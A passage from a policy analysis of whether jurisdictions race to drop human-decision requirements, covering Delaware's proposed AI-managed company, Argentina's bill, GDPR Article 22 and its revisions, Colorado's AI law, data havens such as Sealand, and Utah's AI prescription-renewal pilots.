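The wording may not guarantee that a human is in charge. Bullrich spoke of "physical" people being responsible, but also said that the company's administrative body should include at least one *legal* person competent to control the automated systems. A legal person can be another company. If the final text allows that, whether a human is in charge will depend on who runs the second company. On 20 August the bill was still in the Senate's General Legislation Committee, with weeks of hearings to come.

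This is hard to describe as competition between jurisdictions. The government presented the bill as modernisation and as part of wider deregulation, and it had no established business in automated companies to lose. It then tightened the bill because of objections at home, before any other country had reacted.

An Argentine law would have limited reach. Denmark had to accept Centros, the British company with Danish owners, because Britain and Denmark were both in the European Union. Other governments have no such obligation to Argentina and could refuse to let a company without human managers trade on their territory.

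### What Delaware's draft would allow

Delaware's plan is more detailed, and more radical about who can be manager. Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft dated 2 June, would create the *artificial intelligence company* (AIC). Its manager must be an AI agent, defined as software that makes autonomous decisions "without routine human supervision or intervention". The owner can't change this in the operating agreement. If the company loses its AI agent, the owner must run the business until a new one is appointed. That must happen within 30 days, or a court may dissolve the company. This is the reverse of a human-decision requirement, since a human may manage the company only temporarily.

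Each AIC has one owner, called its member. Individuals cannot apply to the programme, so at first the member would always be a Delaware company or similar organisation. It has to name a human representative, who can act on its behalf. Another human must generally be present during business hours at the office that receives the AIC's legal papers. Neither has to approve anything the AI agent does.

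The member can still retrain the AI agent or close the company. It also decides whether the AIC sues anyone to enforce its rights, although John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the lawyer who led the drafting, told Spotlight Delaware that AI agents could file lawsuits. If the member is a corporation, humans must sit on its board, but if it is an LLC whose owner has agreed to follow a program's decisions, software might exercise the member's powers too. The draft's ban on one AIC owning another does not rule out this arrangement.

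The AI agent must document every action in a signed record. Many legal rules depend on what somebody knew or intended. To make these rules workable for AI agents, the draft would have courts presume that an agent knows any fact it can derive from its training and intends the consequences an ordinarily prudent person would foresee.

A company could form an AIC only within a regulatory sandbox. A committee with ten voting members would decide which applicants to admit. They would include the secretary of state, who would chair it, the attorney general and the chief justice of Delaware's Supreme Court. The committee could also waive other Delaware rules for an applicant, but only if the agency responsible for each rule agreed. Criminal and consumer protection law would still apply.

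The secretary of state, or someone the secretary appoints, would administer the sandbox, with the power to suspend a participant immediately and order its AIC dissolved. The participant could appeal only to the committee, which the secretary chairs. The state could therefore shut down a dangerous company quickly, but the arrangement puts a great deal of trust in the office that registers Delaware's companies.

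Each test could last up to 24 months. The sandbox would close 30 months after it opened, and the act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

An AIC in the sandbox could test its business only with "counterparties", a term the draft limits to companies and other organisations. Luna, for example, could not sell to individual shoppers. The restriction would greatly reduce the number of ordinary people an AIC could harm, but it would not protect bystanders.

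The main attraction for owners is protection from liability. A member does not have to pay an AIC's debts merely because it owns the company. A member loses that protection if it uses the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of the law, or lets the AIC do business that the member knows, or should know, is outside the company's stated purpose. The AIC must also be *adequately capitalised*, which means, among other things, that its assets exceed its liabilities by a minimum amount that the secretary of state would set.

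It is unclear how much protection this gives. Suppose the minimum is $100,000, and an AIC with assets of $300,000 and no debts makes a mistake that costs another firm $1 million. The member has a duty to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and creditors can enforce that duty. Read literally, it requires the member to add about $800,000, bringing assets to $1.1 million, enough to pay the victim in full and still meet the minimum. But under another section, a member is not liable for the company's debts, even "by way of contribution". On that reading, the victim gets at most $300,000 and loses at least $700,000. A judge would have to choose between the two readings, unless the legislature rewrites one of the sections first.

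The answer affects people outside Delaware. If the injured firm is in Ohio, an Ohio court may well apply Ohio law to the mistake itself. But courts usually apply the law of a company's home state when deciding whether a victim can hold its owner liable. Delaware law would therefore set the limit on what people elsewhere can recover, much as South Dakota law came to govern the interest that borrowers in other states paid.

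In most other respects an AIC would be more tightly regulated than the ordinary LLC that an owner can use today.

| | Ordinary Delaware LLC | AIC in the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | Whoever the operating agreement names | An AI agent |
| Members | Any number, of almost any kind | One Delaware organisation |
| Minimum capital | None | Set by the secretary of state |
| Record of decisions | Up to the members | Signed record of every action |
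| Permission | None beyond filing | Committee vote |
| Annual tax | $300 in 2025 | $1,000 |

Someone who only wants software to make the decisions would probably choose the LLC. The AIC would suit a firm that wants legal certainty, or that needs a Delaware rule waived.

### A rival design

The legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein have proposed a different kind of company, the *A-corp*, which AI systems would run and humans would own. They note that one AI model can run as thousands of copies that appear, divide and vanish, so a person harmed by one of them may have no stable defendant to sue. An A-corp would have a name, hold property, answer in court for what its AI systems did, and be traceable to a human owner.

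The A-corp replaces the requirement for a human decision-maker with a requirement for a human owner. Nearly every company already has human owners somewhere up the chain, so this requirement is easy to meet. Like Denmark's rule about the nationality of a ship's master, it therefore gives firms hardly any reason to register elsewhere. However, human ownership does not guarantee that anyone is paying attention to the company. Delaware's draft would require more of owners while the company is running, but it would not require the owner to be human.

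### The case officials make

Delaware's officials have made two competitive arguments for the AIC. The first is in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026), written by Norm Ai's founder and Delaware's secretary of state. They argue that AI agents will do business whatever the law says, and that if the United States offers them no accountable legal form, the activity will "migrate offshore" and onto anonymous systems that no court can reach. They agree with LoPucki that prohibition would fail, but they see this as a reason to offer a legal form, while LoPucki saw it as a threat. Norm Ai leads the public-private partnership developing the framework, so Nay has a commercial interest in it.

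The threat to register abroad is more believable than OpenAI's threat to leave Europe, because registering a company abroad is cheap. But the sandbox seems badly suited to preventing such moves. To join it, a firm must disclose its owner's past convictions and lawsuits, keep a record of everything its AI agent does, and accept that an official can shut the company down. A business that wants to be anonymous would not apply. Most applicants will be firms that would have obeyed the law anyway, and many of those could use an ordinary LLC.

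Patrick Callahan, who chairs the committee behind the draft, has a better argument that does not depend on competition. He told the committee that the investment bank Morgan Stanley already gives AI agents access to its trading platforms, and that there was no clear party to hold accountable when agents' transactions go wrong. A legal form with capital behind it and a public name would help provide one.

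The second competitive argument is about money. This is regulatory competition in the ordinary sense, and Delaware has been open about it. Patibanda-Sanchez told the state's AI Commission in June 2026 that a new type of company would be a "huge benefit to our state's revenues". The sandbox itself could not provide that. Each AIC would bring in $1,000, so Delaware would need about 20,500 of them to add 1% to what it already earns from companies, and the committee would have to approve every one. The secretary of state hopes instead to make the AIC a permanent part of state law if the test goes well.

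Private demand has also played some part. In April 2026 the billionaire Mark Cuban wrote on X that an American state should let anyone form a company with an AI agent and a stablecoin, a digital currency that tracks an ordinary one. Delaware's governor, Matt Meyer, answered "On it!" and linked to the state's sandbox project. The committee had already been working for months before Cuban's post.

### Is it a race yet?

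Neither Argentina nor Delaware has yet removed a requirement for a human decision-maker. Argentina has promised to put a responsible person back into its bill. Quinn reported that Delaware's proposal was still a draft on 19 November 2026 and that nobody had introduced it in the legislature. The proposal would leave unchanged the rule that a corporation's directors must be human. If ordinary LLCs can already follow a program's decisions, the AIC would mainly give official approval, and a clearer form, to something owners can already do, rather than remove a requirement for human decisions.

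There is also no sign that companies are changing states so that AI can run them. No AIC exists, and the companies that recently left Delaware for Texas and Nevada gave other reasons. If Delaware passes its law, new AICs alone would not show that it had drawn business from other states. A firm that moved an existing AI-run business from a Wyoming LLC to a Delaware AIC would be much better evidence.

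The third and fourth links can't be tested until then. Delaware and Argentina were working on their plans at the same time, and Delaware's committee had spent a year on the subject, so the two governments seem more likely to have been responding to the same technology than one following the other.

Delaware's position is nevertheless unusual. In the example of East and West, a small state with little business to lose had the most to gain by dropping a rule first. Delaware is small but already leads the market. It depends on its companies' fees and bears only a little of the harm they do elsewhere, so it has reason to move early to protect its lead. Other states would have reason to worry about a permanent AIC without the sandbox's conditions.

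Congress might intervene before that happens. On 26 October 2026 James Comer, the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Governor Meyer requesting documents about the plan, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). A request for documents is not legislation, but Magnuson argued that Congress is more likely to override a state whose law is unusual, and Delaware would currently be the only state with such a law.

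Cyndie Romer, a state representative who helped with the proposal, has said the legislature will not consider it until 2027. If it passed in mid-2027, the act would expire in mid-2030 unless legislators extended it. Other states could wait for the committee's findings or copy the law before knowing whether it had worked.

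## Did data havens draw data away, and is the right to a human reviewer at risk in the same way?

A firm can copy a database to another country even more easily than it can change a ship's flag or a company's legal home. As soon as European governments began to regulate computerised records in the 1970s, they worried that small countries would become *data havens*, places that offer to hold or process data free of the rules that apply elsewhere.

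Sweden passed the first national data protection law in 1973, and West Germany and France had followed by 1978. These early laws mostly applied to a database only if the computer holding it was in the country. In *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*, Grimmelmann (2012) describes how some companies responded by shipping computers and storage media to countries with looser laws. An association of German detective agencies decided to move its database to Luxembourg. In 1978 Adrian Norman, a British management consultant, published a spoof plan for a data-storage business modelled on Swiss banking. He predicted that small countries would offer data havens much as they offered tax havens.

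Governments responded by agreeing on minimum standards for data protection. The OECD issued privacy guidelines in 1980, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a binding convention for signature in 1981. Both aimed to let personal data move freely among countries that protected it, while allowing governments to stop exports to countries that did not.

A country without a privacy law could still attract a few databases, but its own firms now risked losing access to data from everywhere else. Luxembourg passed a law in 1979. Britain waited until 1984, when it passed one largely to join the convention and protect its companies' business with Europe. Some data had moved, as the second link of a race requires, but the lenient countries then tightened their rules and the strict ones kept theirs. Grimmelmann names few cases of data moving, so the fear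 of data havens may have had more effect than the havens did.

### A data haven in the North Sea

By the 1990s some programmers had come to favour data havens because they wanted to put online speech and commerce beyond the reach of governments. Two of them, Sean Hastings and Ryan Lackey, founded a company called HavenCo, which launched in 2000 on Sealand, a wartime gun platform about seven miles off the English coast. Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had declared the platform an independent principality in 1967, though neither Britain nor the United States recognised it.

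HavenCo rented out space on computers there. It banned spam, child pornography and the laundering of drug money, but otherwise promised customers very little regulation. The founders predicted that annual revenue could reach $65 million by the end of the third year. The company attracted about ten customers, mostly gambling sites, and barely covered its running costs.

Grimmelmann attributes the failure mainly to where the customers were. A company that moved its emails to Sealand still had offices, staff and bank accounts in an ordinary country, where a court could order it to hand the emails over. One HavenCo customer sold unauthorised software that sped up IBM computers. IBM sued the business, and they settled in 2005. Gambling sites had a similar problem. To take payments in a country, they usually had to set up a company there, and they then tended to rent computers there too.

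Other potential customers did not need Sealand. HavenCo's cheapest plan cost $750 a month, and Lackey estimated that its service cost about ten times as much as a comparable one on land. The Tibetan government in exile, once a HavenCo client, later used a company in Arkansas, where American free-speech law protected it well enough. Professional criminals could pay for a server with a stolen credit card, and people could share pirated music from their own computers for free.

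HavenCo also depended on links it did not control. The firm that ran its cable connection to England went bankrupt, which cut HavenCo off for two months, and its satellite link was no faster than a good home connection. In 2002 the Bates family refused to let a customer stream films from Sealand, fearing American pressure on Britain. Later that year the family took over the company. Lackey complained that Sealand had restricted HavenCo more than the United States restricted its internet providers.

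Sealand had dropped nearly every rule, but hardly any activity moved there. The lenient places that did attract data were ordinary countries. Grimmelmann notes that websites carrying hate speech illegal in much of Europe used American servers, while gambling sites that broke American law used European ones. A firm that wanted to avoid human review would probably also look for a country with reliable courts and banks but no law requiring a human reviewer.

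### Choosing a regulator in Ireland

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, made the location of a firm's computers much less important. It covers firms established in the EU, and firms elsewhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour there, so a firm can't escape it by moving its servers.

A company may still be able to choose who enforces EU data protection law. If it operates in several member states, it deals mainly with the regulator of the country where it has its main European base. For Google, Meta, Apple, Microsoft and TikTok, that country is Ireland. Critics have long accused Ireland of going easy on companies that bring it jobs and tax revenue. In 2021 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated that 98% of the major cases other countries had referred to Ireland were still unresolved.

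Ireland's Data Protection Commission responds that, measured by fines, it is the toughest enforcer in Europe. Helen Dixon, who led it at the time, said that about two-thirds of the fines issued across Europe in 2022 came from her office. Between September 2021 and May 2025, the Commission announced ten fines of more than €90 million each, totalling about €4 billion. Most were against Meta.

Some of these fines were larger than Ireland wanted. The European Data Protection Board, made up of national regulators, can overrule the regulator in charge of a case. Ireland proposed fining WhatsApp, which Meta owns, between €30 million and €50 million, and the board's intervention raised the fine to €225 million. In a later case about sending Europeans' data to the United States, Ireland proposed no fine, but the board made it impose one, which came to €1.2 billion. The two interventions added at least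 €1.37 billion, about a third of the €4 billion. Companies have appealed against most of the large fines, and Ireland can't collect the money until the appeals are over.

It is hard to show that lenient enforcement drew companies to Ireland. Google arrived in 2003 and Facebook in 2008, long before the GDPR, and the low corporate tax and English-speaking workforce gave both good reason to come. TikTok is a better example because it put an Irish company in charge of its European users' data only in 2020, after the GDPR took effect. If it chose Ireland for lenient enforcement, it didn't get it, since Ireland fined it €345 million in 2023 and €530 million in 2025.

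A company also needs more than an Irish address to have Ireland as its lead regulator. In January 2019 the French regulator fined Google €50 million. It reasoned that Ireland was not in charge because Google's Irish office did not yet make the decisions about the data in question. France's highest administrative court upheld the fine. The EU has therefore limited competition among its regulators in two ways, by requiring a real base and by letting the other regulators overrule the lead regulator through the board. Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, reports that the EU's top court confirmed in February 2026 that companies can challenge the board's binding decisions.

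### Where the right to human review came from

In 1974 the newspaper *Le Monde* revealed that the French government planned to link its files on citizens through a single identity number. The outcry led to the data protection law of January 1978, which also restricted automated decisions. Judges could not base a ruling that assessed someone's behaviour on an automated profile of them. Officials and companies could use such a profile, but not as the sole basis for a decision.

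The EU extended a version of the French rule to all its members in 1995, and it is now Article 22 of the GDPR. People have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as a refusal of credit. There are three exceptions:

- The decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the firm.
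- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has given explicit consent.

When a firm relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, put their side of the case and contest the result. Article 22 therefore contains two human-decision requirements. A human must take part before the decision unless an exception applies. Under the contract and consent exceptions, a human must look at the decision afterwards, but only if the person asks.

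In December 2023 the EU's top court made the first requirement stricter. The case involved SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. After a lender turned her down, a woman asked SCHUFA to explain her score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Otherwise, two companies could divide a decision between them so that neither appeared to have automated it. The court also treated Article 22 as a ban that applies even if the person never invokes it.

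### Britain allows the decision and keeps the review

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since changed its own version, though much less than some politicians wanted. In 2021 a government taskforce on growth and regulatory reform recommended removing Article 22, arguing that it made automating routine decisions costly and impractical. Most respondents to a public consultation opposed this, and the government dropped the idea.

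The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the ban with a general permission. A firm may now leave a significant decision entirely to software if it has any but one of the ordinary legal grounds for using the data. The old restrictions largely remain for sensitive data, such as health records. The firm must tell people about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide a human reviewer if they ask for one.

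Having a human review decisions only on request can save a lot of work. Suppose a lender gets 100,000 applications a year and an employee needs ten minutes to decide each one, or almost 16,700 hours in total. If software decides and 3% of applicants ask for a human, the reviews take only 500 hours. A right that people have to invoke costs firms little, so they have little reason to move to escape it, but it also means that humans review far fewer cases.

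The motive for the act was at least partly competitive. The government hoped it would help the economy, and when it introduced the bill, it estimated that the whole package would be worth £10 billion over ten years. According to Barczentewicz, the British data regulator now has a legal duty to weigh privacy against innovation and competition. Loring and Ramsden (2026), in *The Regulatory Tide Goes Out*, say that Britain has chosen lighter AI rules than the EU in order to compete on AI adoption.

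But Britain can't use the change to win much European business. A London lender that serves customers in France still has to follow Article 22 for them. Britain also had to keep its law close enough to the EU's for personal data to keep flowing freely from Europe. The European Commission, the EU's executive, extended its approval of British law by six months to examine the new act. In December 2025 it renewed the approval until December 2031, after concluding that British law still gave people essentially equivalent protection. Like the export limits of the 1980s, the prospect of losing that approval limits how far Britain can weaken its law, though it evidently left Britain room to drop the general ban.

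### What the EU's digital omnibus would change

In November 2025 the Commission proposed its own revision of Article 22 as part of the *digital omnibus*, a package of changes to EU laws on data, privacy and AI. The proposal would have replaced the right not to be subject to an automated decision with a list of conditions under which firms may make such decisions. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this moved away from a ban with limited exceptions.

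The Commission also wanted to clarify when an automated decision is "necessary" for a contract. European regulators have read the word narrowly, so that automation is not necessary if the firm could achieve the same thing by another effective method that intrudes less on privacy. Having an employee decide might be such a method. Under the proposal, a firm could automate the decision even if a human could have made it. EDRi (2026) argued that this change would weaken one of the GDPR's strongest safeguards.

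The EU's member states, which negotiate in the Council, resisted the first change and softened the second. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed an early compromise that appeared to keep the structure of Article 22. By May the Council's draft had restored the "right not to be subject" wording. Barczentewicz says this preserves the ban in principle that the court endorsed in the SCHUFA case. The draft had also moved the clarification about contracts to a recital, which guides judges but does not bind them as an article does.

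The recital is still important. In the June draft, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), it allows a firm to fully automate a decision that a human could also make. If several automated methods work equally well, the firm should choose the least intrusive. A lender could use this to argue that software may decide every application and that it need only offer human review to applicants who ask, which is close to the British rule. Barczentewicz adds that the European Data Protection Board would write guidelines on decisions under Article 22, and he expects it to interpret the law strictly. He favours looser rules and regards this as a defect, but people who value human review may find it reassuring.

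The member states agreed on their position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They can't start negotiating the final law until the European Parliament has settled its own position (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). Article 22 therefore remains in force unchanged, and its proposed new wording could still change. Another part of the package has already changed since May, when the draft moved a legal basis for using personal data in AI from an article to a recital. The text the member states approved in October moved it back to an article, according to noyb's *AI* (2026).

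### Was competitiveness the motive?

The EU has said openly that it wants to help its businesses compete. The idea of simplifying its digital laws grew out of a 2024 report by Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, who warned that Europe was falling behind the United States and China in innovation. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *AI deregulation sweeps both sides of the Atlantic* traces the omnibus from that report through the Commission's 2025 "Competitiveness Compass", and argues that the EU and the United States are both deregulating to attract investment. The Council of the EU names competitiveness as an aim in the opening paragraphs of its June draft. When the member states reached agreement in October, Thomas Byrne, an Irish minister, said the measures would "boost competitiveness and innovation".

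These statements concern the whole package. The June draft gives legal certainty as the reason for changing Article 22, and none of these sources mentions a firm that left Europe because of the rule. A government can also want its companies to be more competitive without fearing that they will leave. Article 22 puts European lenders at little disadvantage in Europe, because an American lender that wants European customers has to follow the same rule. The rule may slow European lenders down in other ways, for instance by making new products for their home market more expensive to develop.

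Even judged by its own aims, the package may help the wrong companies. noyb, a privacy campaign group led by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems, argues that the new freedom to use personal data for AI will mostly benefit large American firms, because few European ones have as much data or capital. It also points out that Ireland, which led the negotiations among member states in the second half of 2026, is the European base of most American and Chinese AI companies. That gives Ireland an interest in the outcome, but Germany and other large states also supported the text.

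The Commission proposed its revision five months after Britain passed its act, but this looks more like parallel change than a race. Both governments had heard complaints for years that data protection law held back AI. The EU's stated worry was about the United States and China, and there is no sign that it had lost business to London. Comparison with Britain may have had some influence. Barczentewicz, for example, holds up Britain's new rules on website cookies as a model for the EU.

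### Colorado drops the paperwork and keeps the reviewer

Colorado faced similar complaints but chose different rules to drop. In 2024 it passed what supporters called the first comprehensive AI law in the United States. The law would have required companies that developed or used high-risk AI systems to assess the systems' effects, run risk-management programmes and take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by the software. People harmed by a decision could have appealed, and a human would have reviewed the appeal if technically feasible. Governor Jared Polis signed the law but immediately asked the legislature to revise it, and it never took effect.

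Polis signed its replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. The new law ends the duty to prevent discrimination by algorithms, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), though older civil rights laws still apply. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal news site, reports that the bill the legislature passed requires firms to tell people that they use such software, explain a decision that goes against someone, let that person correct wrong data, and offer "meaningful human review".

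The new law covers software that "materially influences" an important decision about someone. Loring and Ramsden, writing about the draft in April, expected this to include many tools that only score or rank people. Article 22 applies only to decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so a European firm may be able to avoid it by involving an employee in the decision. A firm in Colorado could not avoid the new law this way if the software still materially influenced the decision. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the law will apply to decisions made from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it.

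Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many people in the technology industry feared the 2024 law would lead companies to avoid doing business in Colorado, and Loring and Ramsden list this fear among the causes of the rewrite. As with OpenAI's threat to leave Europe, a firm could escape the law only by giving up its customers there. But Colorado has only about 6 million of the country's 340 million people, so a company would lose much less by leaving it than by leaving Europe. An employer could also avoid some of the rules by hiring in other states.

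Legislators were under several other pressures at the same time:

- Small businesses and school districts complained about the cost of complying, Loring and Ramsden write.
- In December 2025 President Trump issued an order against state AI laws that criticised Colorado's by name.
- A federal court temporarily blocked enforcement of the 2024 law on 27 April 2026, according to Scace (2026), in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*.
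- The state's attorney general had said that he would not enforce it that summer, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler reports.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the rewrite to wider concerns about overregulation, also reflected in the EU's decision to delay its AI Act. Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News that the first had been "pretty aggressive" (*Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, 2026). With so many pressures, it is impossible to say how much the fear of losing companies contributed.

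Colorado's decision to keep human review is more informative. Its legislators could have dropped it along with the risk-management duties, but they made it one of the main parts of the new law. One likely reason is that review on request costs firms little, as in Britain, while firms have to assess their software's risks even if nobody complains. A right to talk to a human is also easier for voters to understand than an impact assessment.

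### Has anyone moved to escape human review?

Companies have moved data to avoid the GDPR as a whole. Until 2018, Facebook's Irish subsidiary was responsible for all Facebook users outside the United States and Canada. In April 2018, a month before the GDPR took effect, Reuters reported that Facebook would transfer responsibility for about 1.5 billion of them, in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America, to its American parent company. Facebook said it would offer the same privacy protections everywhere, but those users could no longer rely on European law to enforce them.

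Facebook did not transfer its users in the EU, because the GDPR would have protected them whichever company was responsible for their data. The people it transferred had come under European law only because the company handling their data was Irish, and Facebook could change that by rewriting its terms of service. This is close to a controlled test of the connecting factor, because the company, the law and the timing were the same for both groups.

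There is no well-known example of a firm that moved its processing specifically to escape human review. This is only weak evidence that none has, because a lender that did so would have no reason to announce it and governments do not collect figures on it. Article 22 was one of many obligations that Facebook avoided for those 1.5 billion people, and probably not the one it cared about most.

EU-based firms that use software to make decisions about people outside the EU would have the strongest reason to move. A bank in Frankfurt that lends to customers in South America through an app has to follow Article 22 for them too, because the bank is established in Germany. It could transfer those customers to a company outside the EU and then follow only the rules of the countries where they live.

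## When one state waives the doctor or the driver, do others follow?

Doctors and drivers work under the law of the place where the patient or the road is, so a state that stops requiring a doctor or a driver should put much less pressure on its neighbours to follow than one that loosens its company law. Several American states have begun to relax both requirements, which now provides some evidence to test this.

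### Utah lets software renew prescriptions

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 and gave it a regulatory sandbox to run. A company that thinks a state rule is blocking its product can ask the office to set the rule aside. The agency that enforces the rule must also sign the agreement, according to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it twice.

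In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic, a start-up that runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors for $39. They announced it in January 2026. Utah residents can use Doctronic's software to renew a prescription that a clinician has already written. The software checks their identity and looks up the prescription in a national pharmacy database, and they answer questions about side effects, allergies and other drugs. It then either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It covers about 190 common drugs, including blood thinners and birth control, but can't renew controlled substances, change a dose or start a new treatment.

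Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), the state's licensing division will not pursue Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its software authorises a prescription renewal. Nor will it pursue a doctor merely for being the named prescriber of such a renewal. Patients can still sue, and federal law still applies.

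The doctor's part shrinks over three phases, which officials described in Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026):

1. A doctor reviews every renewal and must approve it before it goes to a pharmacy.
2. The software sends the renewal itself, and a doctor reviews it soon afterwards.
3. Doctors check a random sample.

Several news reports described the third phase as if it had already begun. Nolan (2026) wrote in *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* that no doctor was required, but reported further down that a doctor would review the first 250 renewals in each category of drug. In July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) still had a headline about renewals "without a doctor", although doctors were approving every one. The state had encouraged the mistake in its launch announcement, *Utah and Doctronic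 Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026), which promised "autonomous AI" and called Doctronic the first AI to prescribe refills legally.

The pilot was still in phase 1 about seven months after it began, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Utah has also made phase 2 harder to reach. The whole pilot could originally advance after 250 prescriptions, but now each group of drugs has to reach 250 separately, and the office must still approve the change. The agreement's first year ended in October 2026. The office wrote in its FAQ that month that any continuation would need a new decision, and it did not mention a move to phase 2.

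Utah has agreed in principle to drop a human-decision requirement, but a clinician still makes the decision during phase 1. A company in phase 1 also saves little on doctors, so all it has gained from the waiver so far is little more than the chance to reach the later phases.

### What doctors found when they checked the software

In May 2026, Utah published results from the first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a recent lab result, before approving the rest. After a second doctor reviewed those cases, the share of recommended renewals that at least one doctor found appropriate rose to 97%.

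Out of 1,000 requests, then, the software would recommend renewing 720. The first doctor would question about 65 of these, and neither doctor would be satisfied with about 22. Of the other 280, which the software passed on, doctors would think about 87 could have been renewed. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the office welcomed this caution and wrote that it was in no hurry to reduce it.

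Doctors also disagree with each other, so 91% agreement is better than it may sound. *Healthcare AI*, a set of State of Utah slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. But the reviewers work for Doctronic, which has an interest in the result, and the state has since started an independent evaluation. Agreement is also only a proxy for the outcome that matters, whether patients stay well.

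There is less evidence on harm and benefit. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* recorded no serious safety incidents and rated disagreements between the software and doctors as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. Outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to trick the system. The office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

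Even if doctors review 250 renewals in phase 1 and find no serious errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 1.2% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would mean 240 serious errors in 20,000 renewals. The real rate may be far lower, but 250 cases are too few to show that. Counting each group of drugs separately at least helps with the riskier ones. If blood thinners made up 2% of requests, the original rule would have let them advance after doctors had reviewed about five blood thinner renewals.

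On 20 April 2026, eleven of the fourteen members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They wrote that a renewal is a clinical decision, because a patient's condition may have changed, and complained that they had heard of the agreement only after the system was running. State officials refused the next day. They pointed out that doctors were reviewing every renewal, reminded the board that its role was advisory, and suggested that a joint letter written outside a public meeting sidestepped the state's open-meetings law.

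Relations have since improved. The board now has a working group that sees new proposals, and the state has removed two drugs from Doctronic's list, including one for irregular heartbeats. The board could influence the pilot's terms but couldn't stop it, which is less protection than one might expect a licensed profession to have in its own state.

### From renewals to first prescriptions

In autumn 2026 Utah went further and let software start a treatment. Nolla Health's app looks at photographs of an adult's face, asks questions and chooses among approved acne creams. It can't prescribe pills or treat severe acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a doctor will approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the software will prescribe by itself and a doctor will review its decisions daily. After that, doctors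 will review a weekly sample. The state's FAQ describes stricter terms, with two doctors approving every prescription in the first stage. The pilot runs until 5 October 2027.

Acne treatment is a sensible place to begin because a bad cream does limited damage. But choosing a treatment involves a diagnosis, and renewing one mostly doesn't. Doctronic's founders have already said they would like to move on to new prescriptions, such as antibiotics. Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor who commented on the Doctronic pilot, warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny again.

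Utah has other pilots. Legion Health's software renews psychiatric prescriptions, with doctors reviewing the first 250 requests. The state has also approved another renewal service and a physical therapy app, and has asked the medical board to help assess about 40 new proposals.

### Have other states copied Utah?

*Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press story in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that Texas and Wyoming are also waiving rules for AI. Arizona has a sandbox, and Doctronic has talked to regulators there. But a sandbox only gives officials the power to waive rules, and a state may use it for something quite different from prescriptions. Arizona and Texas also set up their sandboxes before Utah announced the Doctronic pilot, so they can't have done so in response to it.

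Legislators in Iowa, Idaho and some other states have proposed bills to license AI medical services, which would let software practise without a temporary waiver. Many of the bills follow a template from the Cicero Institute, a think tank founded by Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the software company Palantir. Adam Meier, the institute's director of health policy, argues that resistance to medical AI comes mainly from health workers' fears for their incomes, and that the first state to act will take the "slings and arrows".

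In the example of East and West, the first state to drop the rule gained business and the others suffered. Meier, however, thinks the first state suffers politically and later ones face less difficulty, which would give each state a reason to wait rather than race. Meier is probably right that doctors have an economic interest in the rule, but that doesn't refute their argument. The chair of Utah's medical board, Alan Smith, points out that a blood thinner can become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last visit.

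The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is supposed to oversee software that directly affects medical decisions, but it has indicated that it will take a hands-off approach, which leaves states largely free to set their own rules. It has not authorised any AI chatbot. Doctronic's executives would not say whether they had asked for its permission. They regard their software as practising medicine, which states regulate, rather than as a medical device, which the FDA regulates. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, notes that a state sandbox can't waive federal law, so the FDA could still object.

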